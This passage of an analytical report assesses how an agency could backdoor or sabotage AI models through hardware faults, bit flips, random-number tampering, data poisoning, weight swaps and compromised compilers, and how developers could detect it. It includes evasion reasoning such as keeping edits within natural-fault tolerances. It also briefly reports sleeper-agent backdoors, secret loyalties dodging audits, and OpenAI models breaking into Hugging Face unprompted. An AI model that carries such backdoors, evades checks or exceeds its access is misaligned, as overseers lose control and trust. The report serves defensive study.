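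Error correction doesn't reliably stop these attacks. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) turned it off on four workstation GPUs and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. With error correction on, their test of part of an A6000's memory caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair. In one further case, three bits flipped together and the hardware changed them to another wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers used such errors to crash the GPU and to gain full control of the host computer. They didn't alter a model, but an intruder with that much control could change the weights in memory directly.

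These results don't yet extend to the chips that train frontier models, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer caused no observed flips on NVIDIA's A100, and GPUThor caused none on the A30, both of which use HBM. GPUThor also failed on three data-centre cards with other types of memory, the A10, L4 and L40. HBM may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in an older version of HBM began to flip after roughly 20,000 rapid accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. They also say that error correction built into the A100's memory may have hidden single flips. Newer chips have such correction too, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

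Rowhammer may not matter much to an intelligence agency. It helps someone who can run an ordinary program on a machine but lacks the privileges to change other people's data. In the experiments that altered models, the attacker shared a GPU with the victim, which a frontier developer has little reason to allow. An agency that controls the driver or firmware may be able to write to memory without Rowhammer. The research is relevant to such an agency mainly because it shows how few bits need to change to alter a model.

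### Backdoors from flipped bits

OneFlip, published in 2025, was designed to create a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping a single bit. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tried it on three ordinary memory modules in a desktop computer, using a small classifier that normally had an accuracy of about 90%. OneFlip worked well on one module, but on another the trigger succeeded only 66.7% of the time and accuracy on normal images fell to 64.2%. Hammering had also flipped bits that the attack wasn't supposed to touch.

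In the researchers' own method, ROBBIN, the attacker first maps the weak bits in each memory module, then designs the backdoor around them. The trigger worked about 90% of the time on all three modules, while accuracy stayed above 83%. The attacker needed a copy of the model, time to map the memory and some control over where the computer placed the weights. Restarting the model from disk removed the backdoor.

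The flipped bits account for only part of the 90% figure. The trigger was a patch in the corner of the image, designed to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. For the smaller of the two main classifiers, Roy and colleagues report that the patch succeeded 49% or 62% of the time, depending on the number format, without any change to the weights. On the module used for this comparison, the flipped bits added about 41 or 33 percentage points. The flipped bits also lowered accuracy on normal images by about five points, which a developer who regularly tested the running model would probably notice.

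### Language models

Researchers have also attacked language models, which are closer than these small classifiers to the systems an agency would care about. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) flipped a single bit in each of several models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. The models' accuracy fell below random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on a test of whether sentences are positive or negative. Each altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a search for abnormally large values would have missed it.

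Other flips waste the operator's money. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models write until they reached their maximum length on more than 90% of prompts. The operator would pay for the extra text, although users would soon complain. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) finds that some of the less damaging flips make models produce blank lines or spaces unusually often. It suggests a trade-off between how much harm a flip does and how well it stays hidden.

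All of this is sabotage, but the evidence for subversion is thinner. According to *TFL* (2026), an attack called PrisonBreak needed at most 25 bit flips to make a language model produce harmful content despite its safety training, so a tiny change can affect a broad disposition as well as accuracy. This isn't a backdoor, though, because the model's refusals fail for everyone, and a routine safety test might reveal that. *TFL* also says that most earlier attacks on language models gave the attacker no control over specific outputs, and it proposes a method for targeting such outputs.

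Attackers have usually needed the weights and some data to work out which bits to flip. *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes a way to steer a language model that requires knowing only its architecture. If this worked on frontier models, an agency might not have to steal the weights first. It could choose the bits using another computer, but it would still have to find them in memory inside a guarded data centre and change them there.

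### Honest chips and an altered model

In the backdoors that Möller and colleagues describe, the attacker leaves the chips and drivers alone and alters the stored weights so that the model misbehaves only on some kinds of chip. This could easily be mistaken for a hardware attack, since the same file gives different answers on different machines.

It works because computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different GPUs group additions differently. In one of the researchers' examples, a sum that should equal exactly 1 comes to 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences are usually harmless, but the researchers altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture fell almost exactly on the border between two labels, where the rounding determined which label the classifier chose.

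The researchers tested three classifiers on five NVIDIA GPU configurations. The attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts on average for each chip and model, excluding two versions of the A100 that sometimes gave identical results. The altered classifiers typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. In most cases, the researchers could also make a model misbehave on one type of chip and give the correct answer on all the others.

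An attacker could use this to get a model through tests on one kind of chip and have it fail on another, for example if an evaluator uses older GPUs than the developer's customers do. But each backdoor affects particular inputs the attacker chose in advance. The method worked more than half the time for up to four pictures and became ineffective beyond that. After one small step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked. The researchers tested only image classifiers, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a language model, which writes its answers one token at a time.

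The finding also makes altered execution harder to detect. If two chips that haven't been tampered with can give slightly different results, a developer comparing them has to tolerate small discrepancies. An attacker might be able to hide a change within that tolerance, although a change large enough to alter the model's answers would be harder to hide.

### Reaching a frontier model

Most of the backdoor experiments used small image classifiers, and each attack typically took place on one device. A frontier model is usually too large for a single chip, so the developer divides its weights among several and runs many copies of the whole arrangement. To plant a chosen behaviour from inside a chip, an attacker would have to know:

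- what the weights are, or enough about the model to work out which changes would produce the behaviour
- which chip holds each of those weights, at what address and in what number format
- how the trigger will look by the time it reaches that chip, where a user's words have become long lists of numbers
- when the developer changes any of this, and how to send the chip new instructions afterwards

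The last requirement may be the hardest to keep meeting, because a developer can change the layout by releasing a new model, using a more compact number format or spreading the weights over more chips. fast16's makers supported several versions of their victims' software, but they had only a few programs to follow, and those probably changed less often than an AI company's software does.

Access at a higher level makes some of this easier. An intruder who controls the driver can see which routines run and how much memory each one uses, and might be able to copy the weights out. Someone who alters the compiler can learn the layout as the compiler creates it. An attacker confined to a circuit sees little more than numbers and addresses. The software just beneath the developer's code may therefore be the most practical place to subvert a running model, but developers are also more likely to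 be able to inspect it.

If a developer splits requests equally among R copies of a model and an attacker has altered m of them, the attack affects m/R of the requests, so altering one copy out of 500 would affect 0.2%. A trojan in every chip of a given type would reach all the copies, but the attacker would have to program each chip without any of the owners noticing.

Sabotage requires much less knowledge but is less useful at this stage. If a running model starts producing nonsense, the operator can reload it from the clean file or move it to another machine. An attacker could cause outages and extra costs, but the developer would still have its model.

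The experiments more closely match the case of a model that someone runs on a few machines and rarely updates. A ministry might download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own servers. A foreign agency could download the same weights, take its time working out the changes, and test them on identical hardware before touching the ministry's machines. A military that approves each new version slowly would also give an attacker time to prepare, although its models and machines may be harder to reach. For now, altering execution seems more realistic against installations like these than against a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

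## Altering what a model learns

Tampering with training could change a model's stored weights, so that every copy would include the change, even on clean machines, whereas tampering with a running model affects only the machines an attacker has reached. The attacker would need access only during the training run, but would have to work out which of billions of weights to change, and by how much, while training kept changing all of them.

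### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what a lower layer of the computing stack handles (numbers and memory addresses) and what those numbers represent in the model. A GPU driver moves arrays of numbers between memory and the chip. The arrays have no labels identifying a fact about North Korea or a habit of writing insecure code, and each such fact or habit is spread over many weights.

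A saboteur mostly doesn't need to know what the numbers stand for, because large enough errors will ruin a training run anyway. Small random errors do much less harm, because they partly cancel out. Over T training steps, random errors of a given size move the weights by roughly √T times that size, while errors that always push in the same direction move them by T times that size. Over a million steps, the consistent errors move the weights about a thousand times further.

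To teach a model something, an attacker needs to keep pushing its weights in the right direction, and very few directions are close to right. In a model with n weights, a direction picked at random typically overlaps with the right one by only about 1/√n, where 1 is a perfect match. For 100 billion weights, that is about three millionths.

Developers find the right direction by calculating the gradient on examples of the behaviour they want, and an attacker could do the same. Suppose a batch contains B ordinary examples with an average gradient of g, and the attacker adds m examples with an average gradient of p. Training then uses

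g′ = (B × g + m × p) / (B + m)

An attacker who controlled the arithmetic used in training could produce the same gradients as poisoned data without changing the data. In principle, corrupted arithmetic can therefore teach a model anything that poisoned data can. But the attacker would have to run the model on the poisoned examples to calculate their effect on the gradient, and repeat this at every step because the weights change. This amounts to hiding a second training process inside the first. If the attacker poisoned the data instead, the developer's chips would do these calculations as part of normal training.

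### Faults during training

Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *FooBaR*, describe what they believe was the first attack to cause faults during training and leave a backdoor that needs no further tampering. They targeted ReLU, a function that many neural networks apply to the output of each artificial neuron:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If a fault makes the processor skip a certain instruction, a neuron's output is 0 whatever its input. Researchers forced some neurons' outputs to 0 whenever the network was training on images from one chosen class. After training, they could calculate other images that produced the same zeros, and the network would assign those images to the chosen class.

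In tests on two small networks that read handwritten digits, between 60% and 100% of the calculated images fooled the network, even when the attack affected as few as 25 neurons. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed high. The images looked like other pictures with noise added, so a person would not have mistaken them for digits.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to three larger image classifiers, causing faults during fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and up to 98.3% of them fooled the most vulnerable classifier. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 0.8%. Retraining the classifiers on the misleading images cut the attack's success rate to about 5%, but a developer would need to know about the attack to make such images.

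An attacker who has a clean classifier's weights can often find images that mislead it too, so the faults explain only part of the 98.3%. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues say their method finds such images faster than the usual methods and changes the pictures less.

Both papers assume that the attacker can cause the faults. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Breier and others used a laser to cause faults in a running network. Equipment costing less than $100 can also make a chip skip instructions, but few outsiders can get near a training server. A compromised driver or compiler would be a more practical way to produce the same zeros, and Breier and colleagues note that software could insert the backdoor too.

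The attacker in these experiments can see which class of picture the network is learning from, so they don't have to bridge the semantic gap. A batch of text for a language model mixes passages on thousands of subjects and usually has no such labels. An attacker would have to recognise the relevant passages and then know which neurons to alter. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues also assume access to the classifier's weights and code, which an agency would have to steal from a frontier developer.

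### The order of the examples

In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can influence training by changing only the order of the training examples, even when every example is genuine and correctly labelled. On small image and text classifiers, a bad order could slow learning or undo much of it. The researchers also planted backdoors in image classifiers by choosing groups of clean examples whose average gradient resembled that of poisoned ones.

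The order of training batches matters because each batch changes the weights before the next one arrives. However, a single training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate, η, while swapping two neighbouring batches changes the final weights only by an amount proportional to η². Since η is small, one swap has very little effect. An attacker would need to control the order for a long stretch of training, or choose which examples go into each batch.

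A lower layer could reorder the training data through the storage system or the library that loads the data, but the attacker would have to work out which order to use. Shumailov and colleagues could estimate each example's effect with a smaller model trained alongside the main one. Doing the same for a large language model would take a lot of computing power, and the attacker would need to read far ahead in the data to find suitable passages. Developers also tend to fix the order in advance so that they can resume a run after a crash, which gives them a record to compare with what the chips received.

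It seems plausible that an attacker could sabotage a language model by reordering its training data, for example by grouping similar passages together, which doesn't require calculating any gradients. Planting a chosen behaviour this way in such a large model is much further from what the published experiments have shown.

### Chosen random numbers

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and to shuffle the data. The developer's code requests them, but a library running on the GPU usually produces them. Someone who controlled that library could supply numbers that looked random but weren't.

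*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant a backdoor in one class of models. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It can then get any rejected application approved by slightly changing a few details.

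The proof concerns a method called random Fourier features, which turns an input x into a list of features:

Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b))

G is a table of random numbers and b is a list of random offsets. Both stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the weights that combine the features into a yes or a no. In the backdoored version, G has a hidden relationship to a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every feature changes sign, which flips the classifier's decision.

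"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one, even with the complete model, the training data and the random numbers. This depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The problem is to tell whether a large set of points in many dimensions follows an ordinary bell curve in every direction or bunches into thin parallel layers along one secret direction. An efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, and cryptographers believe those problems are hard even for quantum computers.

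Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor using only standard scientific software, which shows that the method doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, either in their numbers or in their behaviour, but the claim that no test could find the backdoor still rests on the proof. The lead author gives an NSA email address, and the others work at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The NSA is also responsible for defending government systems, so the paper isn't evidence that the agency has used such a backdoor.

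The result doesn't carry over directly to today's language models, for several reasons:

- Training never changes G, whereas it repeatedly updates nearly all of a language model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well this kind of backdoor would survive further training.
- The key is a small change to a list of continuous numbers. Text consists of separate tokens, and there is no such thing as adding 0.01 to a word. Images and sound are closer to what the proof requires, so a model that accepts them may be more exposed.
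- Flipping a yes to a no is much simpler than making a model write insecure software.

The paper has a similar result for networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons, based on a different assumption. It also shows how to use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier, and this backdoor can survive further training. But the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to people who can query the model without inspecting its weights. Someone who inspected the weights might find the added components. To plant this backdoor, an attacker would also have to alter the model itself, not just its random numbers.

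*Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks, which need few resources, on the random number generators that AI software uses most. Such weaknesses may help an attacker predict a generator's output, but to plant the Fourier backdoor, the attacker would have to choose the output, which probably means replacing the generator.

Developers have a fairly simple defence, which is to choose the random number generator's seed, recreate the initial weights on an unrelated machine and compare the two sets. They should match, because a generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as having the customer supply the random numbers or several servers generate them jointly. In a later talk, *On Trust*, Goldwasser (2024) argued for verifying training as it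 happens, because an audit of the finished model may miss the backdoor. She acknowledged that cryptographic methods are still hard to apply to large models.

### Traces of the GPU in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that some published models still contain traces of the GPU that generated their initial weights. His Unemployment Labs analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, concludes that the initial weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group probably came from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

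The trace comes from how a GPU divides the work of generating a model's random initial weights. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, one fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the list of weights. If 40 share it, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81. The arrangement therefore depends on how many processing units the chip has. Training overwrites most of the initial values, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

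DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement. In a search that large, the best match expected by chance is about 8 standard deviations, but the best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. In a physical test, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, while an older H100 failed to reproduce them.

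Outside checks are limited so far. According to Soha's Vietnamese news article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he hasn't named them. As of mid-November, the public code didn't cover two of the six models, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical GPUs. The report itself says the evidence supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. DePue was less careful on social media, where he claimed to have "conclusive forensic evidence", as quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026).

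If DePue is right, a lower layer can leave a mark on a model that survives training. That doesn't show that someone could use random numbers to plant a behaviour in a language model. The values that survive exactly are mostly ones training never used, so they probably have little effect on how the model handles ordinary text. Other weights keep only a faint statistical resemblance to their initial values. The finding may be more useful to defenders, because it shows that someone can recreate parts of a large model's initial weights years later, even without its developer's help.

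### Replacing data or weights

The semantic gap is narrowest at the start of the training pipeline, where the data is still text. Even after software has turned the text into tokens, anyone with the tokeniser's vocabulary can turn it back. An attacker who controlled the storage system, the hypervisor or the driver that copies batches to the GPU could replace some passages with others. This would be an ordinary data-poisoning attack carried out through low-level access, and the developer's own training process would teach the model the altered text.

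The replacement text may not need to be long. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The simple backdoor made the models write gibberish when they read a trigger phrase. Larger models needed about the same number of documents as smaller ones.

If each document contains about 1,150 tokens, 250 of them contain about 287,000. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, their share would be

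287,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000003

or roughly three parts in a billion. A developer who read a million documents of that length, chosen at random, would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing even one of them.

It is only an assumption that 250 documents would be enough at that scale. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens, about one in a million of them poisoned. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens is nearly 400 times larger. Banerjee and Aarne think a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, and they cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. That makes the assumption more plausible, but neither study tested it on a frontier model. Teaching a model a subtle behaviour, such as favouring one government's position only in certain diplomatic contexts, might also take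 many more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

Someone who wants to poison web data doesn't need low-level access. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users get around the model's safety restrictions. But an outsider can't be sure that a developer will collect the text or that the developer's filters will keep it. Someone with low-level access could remove that uncertainty by replacing documents after filtering.

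Low-level access would probably be more valuable during post-training, when developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training datasets are smaller and mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne think that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison them, and that developers probably check them less thoroughly than text from the web. A compromised storage server could give an agency much of that access without an employee's help.

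Reading the data may not reveal the poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another, a model generalised from related examples and acquired a backdoor, although neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in its training data. An attacker who replaced batches only in memory would also leave the stored files unchanged.

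An agency could also steal a copy of the model's weights, train it to behave as the agency wanted, and replace the original with the result. It could do the training on its own machines and test the altered model before using it. The best opportunity for the replacement might come after a hardware failure, when the developer resumes training from the latest checkpoint. The developer's later training would then build on the agency's version, though it might also weaken the planted behaviour.

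Banerjee and Aarne consider crude changes to weights fairly easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero is obvious, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the loss. But if an agency swapped in a model it had carefully trained on a small set of poisoned examples, that model might show neither sign. To detect such a swap, they recommend signing each checkpoint and comparing its hash before use. This should expose a swapped file, but not weights that someone altered in memory before the save.

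### Through the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method heavily to teach models to write software and solve mathematical problems. Because part of the training data comes from running the model, an attacker who alters how the model runs might be able to change what it learns.

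A compromised compiler on the machines that generate answers during training could change a model's weights, even if those weights were clean to begin with. The compiler could make the model add a certain flaw to some of the code it writes. If the tests don't check for that flaw, the code can still get a high score, and training then adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. The model could keep writing the flaw even after it moves to machines with an uncompromised compiler.

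Whether this would work depends partly on how the developer uses the scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the adjustment for an answer y to a problem x is proportional to

(r − r̄) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the answer's score, r̄ is the average score for that problem, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The gradient ∇ shows how to change the weights to make the answer more likely. Training makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. If the flaw has no effect on the score, it appears about equally in both groups and the adjustments roughly cancel. The flaw would spread only if answers containing it tended to score higher.

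Some developers instead keep the best answers and train the model to imitate them. Much less cancels out this way, because the model copies everything in the chosen answers, including any flaw that didn't affect their scores.

Many developers also compare the probabilities that their answer-generating software and their training software assign to the same text, because the two differ slightly in their numerical results. Text to which the clean weights assign a very low probability would stand out in this comparison, or count for less in training, unless the attacker could also falsify the probabilities. An attacker could more easily hide a flaw that the model sometimes introduces anyway.

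This risk is inferred from how reinforcement learning works, not from a demonstrated attack on a frontier model. Developers often generate answers on different machines from the ones that update the weights, so a developer that guarded only the machines that update the weights could still end up with altered weights.

### Biases, backdoors and loyalties

How much of this counts as evidence for subversion depends on what the agency wants the model to do. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the easiest form to detect, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. An agency could introduce such a bias from a lower layer by replacing training data, but it would gain little from that much effort because the bias would be so visible.

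The strongest evidence is for backdoors. Researchers have planted them in image classifiers by causing faults during training and by changing the order of the training data. They have also planted them in classifiers with random, untrained features by choosing the random numbers. In language models with billions of parameters, they have planted simple backdoors by changing the data directly, which required no access to hardware or drivers. Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" research found that some backdoors in language models survive later safety training. An agency that could replace a frontier developer's post-training data could therefore probably plant a simple backdoor. Each part of that operation has a precedent, but no public experiment has combined them on a frontier model.

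A secret loyalty that needs no trigger is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that today's models are capable enough to pursue an attacker's interests on their own across many situations, though they think this could change soon. Their judgement may already need revising, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face unprompted. It is also unclear what training examples would give even a capable enough model a lasting loyalty to one government. An agency would have to solve that problem whether it delivered the examples through a driver, an employee or a public website.

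## Whether the tampering would be noticed

A finished model is a file that no longer changes, so its developer can compute a hash once, sign it and give it to anyone who needs to check a copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that operators also periodically repeat the check on models they are serving, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

A model in training can't be checked against a known hash. Every step changes nearly all its weights, so nobody knows the right hash for step 500,000 until a machine has carried it out. A compromised machine would produce altered weights and a hash that matches them. Attestation can confirm which firmware and drivers a cluster started with, but it doesn't check the cluster's arithmetic. The developer can look for symptoms of tampering, such as a jump in the loss, or pay to repeat some of the work on another machine.

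### Loss curves and checkpoints

Banerjee and Aarne's view that crude edits to the weights are easy to detect depends partly on developers recording the loss at each checkpoint. Zeroed weights are easy to count, but the effect of random noise depends on its size. If someone adds a small change δ to the weights w, the loss L becomes roughly

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Random noise has no preferred direction, so g·δ averages out to about zero. The last term grows with the square of the noise, so noise ten times smaller raises the loss about a hundred times less. A saboteur could make the noise too small to see, but it would then do very little damage, and later training would probably repair some of it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore seem to be right about crude edits.

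The argument that tampering would be noticed is weaker for deliberately designed edits. Developers usually measure the loss on a fixed set of ordinary text. If a planted behaviour affects a share p of that text and changes the loss on that share by Δ, the average loss changes by only p × Δ. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text, p is zero and the average does not change.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained secret loyalties into three language models and found that each model's predictions on ordinary conversations differed from the original's by at most 0.0043 nats per token. That is roughly how much the loss would rise on text like the original model's own. They had penalised the models for drifting, and an attacker could do the same. For comparison, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as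 a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained a small language model from ten different random starting points and found that its loss varied by about 0.006. The comparison is loose because the models differ, and a developer that tests two neighbouring checkpoints on the same text can see smaller changes. But a rise of 0.004 wouldn't give anyone much reason to suspect a secret loyalty.

Developers can also miss sabotage that starts early and stays small. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring and capability tests to expose a sabotaged model fairly easily. That is plausible if performance drops suddenly, but developers have no model from an otherwise identical, untampered run to compare with. If a run is slightly worse from its first step, engineers may blame the data or the settings, much as fast16's victims seem to have blamed their software. Engineers can predict a large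 run's loss from smaller runs, but that doesn't help if the smaller runs used the same compromised driver.

### Errors that nobody intended

An untouched cluster also produces small discrepancies, partly because different chips round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software version and random seed and turned on the settings meant to make results repeatable, but the models still diverged. Models that diverge this way can have similar overall accuracy but answer many individual questions differently.

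Faulty hardware causes larger errors. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error message. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version used about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while Gemini was training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures and describes an experiment on real faulty machines.

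"Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training" compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones. Each faulty machine and its healthy partner trained the same model, using software that gave identical results on any two healthy machines, so every difference came from a fault. At worst, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to that on its healthy partner, while their weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for about 450 steps and then began to diverge, so a machine that passes a test before training may still produce errors later.

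The faults did more harm in some fine-tuning runs. Most of the fine-tuned models scored about as well as the clean one, but one faulty machine caused a loss spike near the end of a run and produced a model that got every test question wrong. Each faulty machine trained a whole model by itself, so its errors had more effect than they would in a large cluster that averages gradients across machines.

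Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately caused faults in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They used NVBit, a tool that intercepts compiled routines as they start on an NVIDIA GPU and adds instructions to them. The added instructions flipped chosen bits just before a multiplication and restored them afterwards, without changing the training program's source code. In the detailed tests on their smallest model, the loss usually stayed close to normal, but the weights always differed from those of a fault-free run. The researchers were studying accidents and did not try to choose what the model would learn, but they showed that software beneath the training code can change a language model's weights without much effect on the loss.

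Natural hardware faults could hide sabotage. Engineers who find a machine giving wrong answers will probably remove it, go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue training, since hardware failure is a far more likely explanation than sabotage. An attacker could keep each error within the range of natural faults but make all the errors push the weights in the same direction, which moves them much further than random errors do.

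Developers have reasons to look for silent data corruption even if they don't suspect tampering, and some of the same checks would expose careless tampering. Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest step when one appears. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several protections, including repeating the calculations in which errors did the most lasting harm. This slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on models of about a billion parameters. But an attacker who knew what such checks detect could stay below their thresholds, and a compromised chip that repeats its own calculation may make the same change again.

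Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare group of chips to repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare the gradients. They say Google used something similar on standby machines for Gemini. With 100 groups, the spare one adds about 1% to the computing. If one group's gradient is wrong at every step, there is a 95% chance of catching it within about 300 steps. This would work well against an agency that had altered a few servers in transit, but not against a malicious driver release, because the spare group would run the same driver and get the same wrong gradient.

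### Repeating parts of the run

A more general check repeats parts of the training on separate hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this as a way for governments to verify that companies and other governments were following agreed rules on training. He assumed that the developer might lie. A developer that suspects its own machines can use much the same procedure and has no reason to hide anything from itself:

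1. Before training, record the data, its order, the settings and the random seed, and store a hash of this record where the cluster can't change it.
2. During training, save a checkpoint every k steps.
3. Pick some checkpoints at random. Load each one on an independent machine and repeat the next k steps with the recorded data.
4. Compare the result, W′, with the checkpoint W that the cluster saved at the same point, and accept it if the distance between them is smaller than a tolerance ε:

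‖W − W′‖ < ε

The tolerance allows for differences in rounding. Repeating the whole run would be more thorough, but would cost as much computing as the original.

Shavit's procedure builds on proof-of-learning, which other researchers designed in 2021 so that a company could show it had trained a model. Later work found ways to forge a training record that passed the check with less computation than honest training. Srivastava and colleagues trace the weakness to the check's tolerance for records that are only approximately right. Forgery should be harder for an intruder in the developer's cluster than for a dishonest developer, who can make up the whole record. The intruder has to match data and settings that the developer recorded elsewhere. Shavit also points out that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

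*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) compared spot checks like these with a method that uses only statistics from the run. The experiments trained three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The statistics could reveal an attacker who reversed the sign of many gradients. If a share s has the wrong sign, one measure of how consistently the gradients point in one direction falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, so reversing 10% reduces it to 64%. No statistical test could distinguish honest training from a run fabricated by copying a real run's statistics, but repeating randomly chosen segments did expose the fabrication.

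The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, mostly because the person checking also trained a reference model. The spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run. A frontier developer could skip the reference model, but each spot check would take far longer on a frontier model than on these tiny networks.

Spot checks can expose altered gradients, weights changed in memory, reordered data and random numbers that don't match the seed. But they miss poisoned text that was already in the dataset when the developer recorded it, because the independent machine would train on the same text. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning if a compromised compiler changes the answers a model writes during training. Those answers become part of the recorded data, so repeating the training steps on them gives a perfect match.

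The developer would therefore have to recheck some of the answers as well. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that this can be done on NVIDIA hardware without using slower settings. The software must avoid operations in which many parts of the chip add to the same number in no fixed order, and the operator must record details such as the chip model and the exact weights. Checking a sparse random sample then takes tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the system is. The method is aimed at an operator that misreports some percentage of its work, so it could miss a change to only a handful of answers.

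### How many steps to recheck

Suppose a run has N steps, an attacker has altered a of them, and the developer rechecks n steps at random. Each altered step has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so the chance of hitting at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵃ

For a run of one million steps, a 95% chance of hitting an altered step requires the following:

| Altered steps | Steps to recheck | Share of the run |
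|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar formula for fabricated segments, and their measurements roughly matched it.

Rechecking 3,000 steps is feasible. If the original run took 90 days on 10,000 chips, a separate cluster of 100 chips would need about 27 days to repeat those steps, which are 0.3% of the run, assuming the model fits on that many chips and runs as efficiently. Rechecking 259,000 steps on the same cluster would take more than six years.

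The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how many steps an attacker alters. In Anthropic's experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If an attacker inserted each document into a different batch, rechecking about 12,000 steps would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered step. Putting all 250 into ten batches would raise that number to 259,000. It isn't clear that the backdoor would still work if the model saw all the poison in a few steps and then trained normally for months, but an attacker could insert the poison near the end of training.

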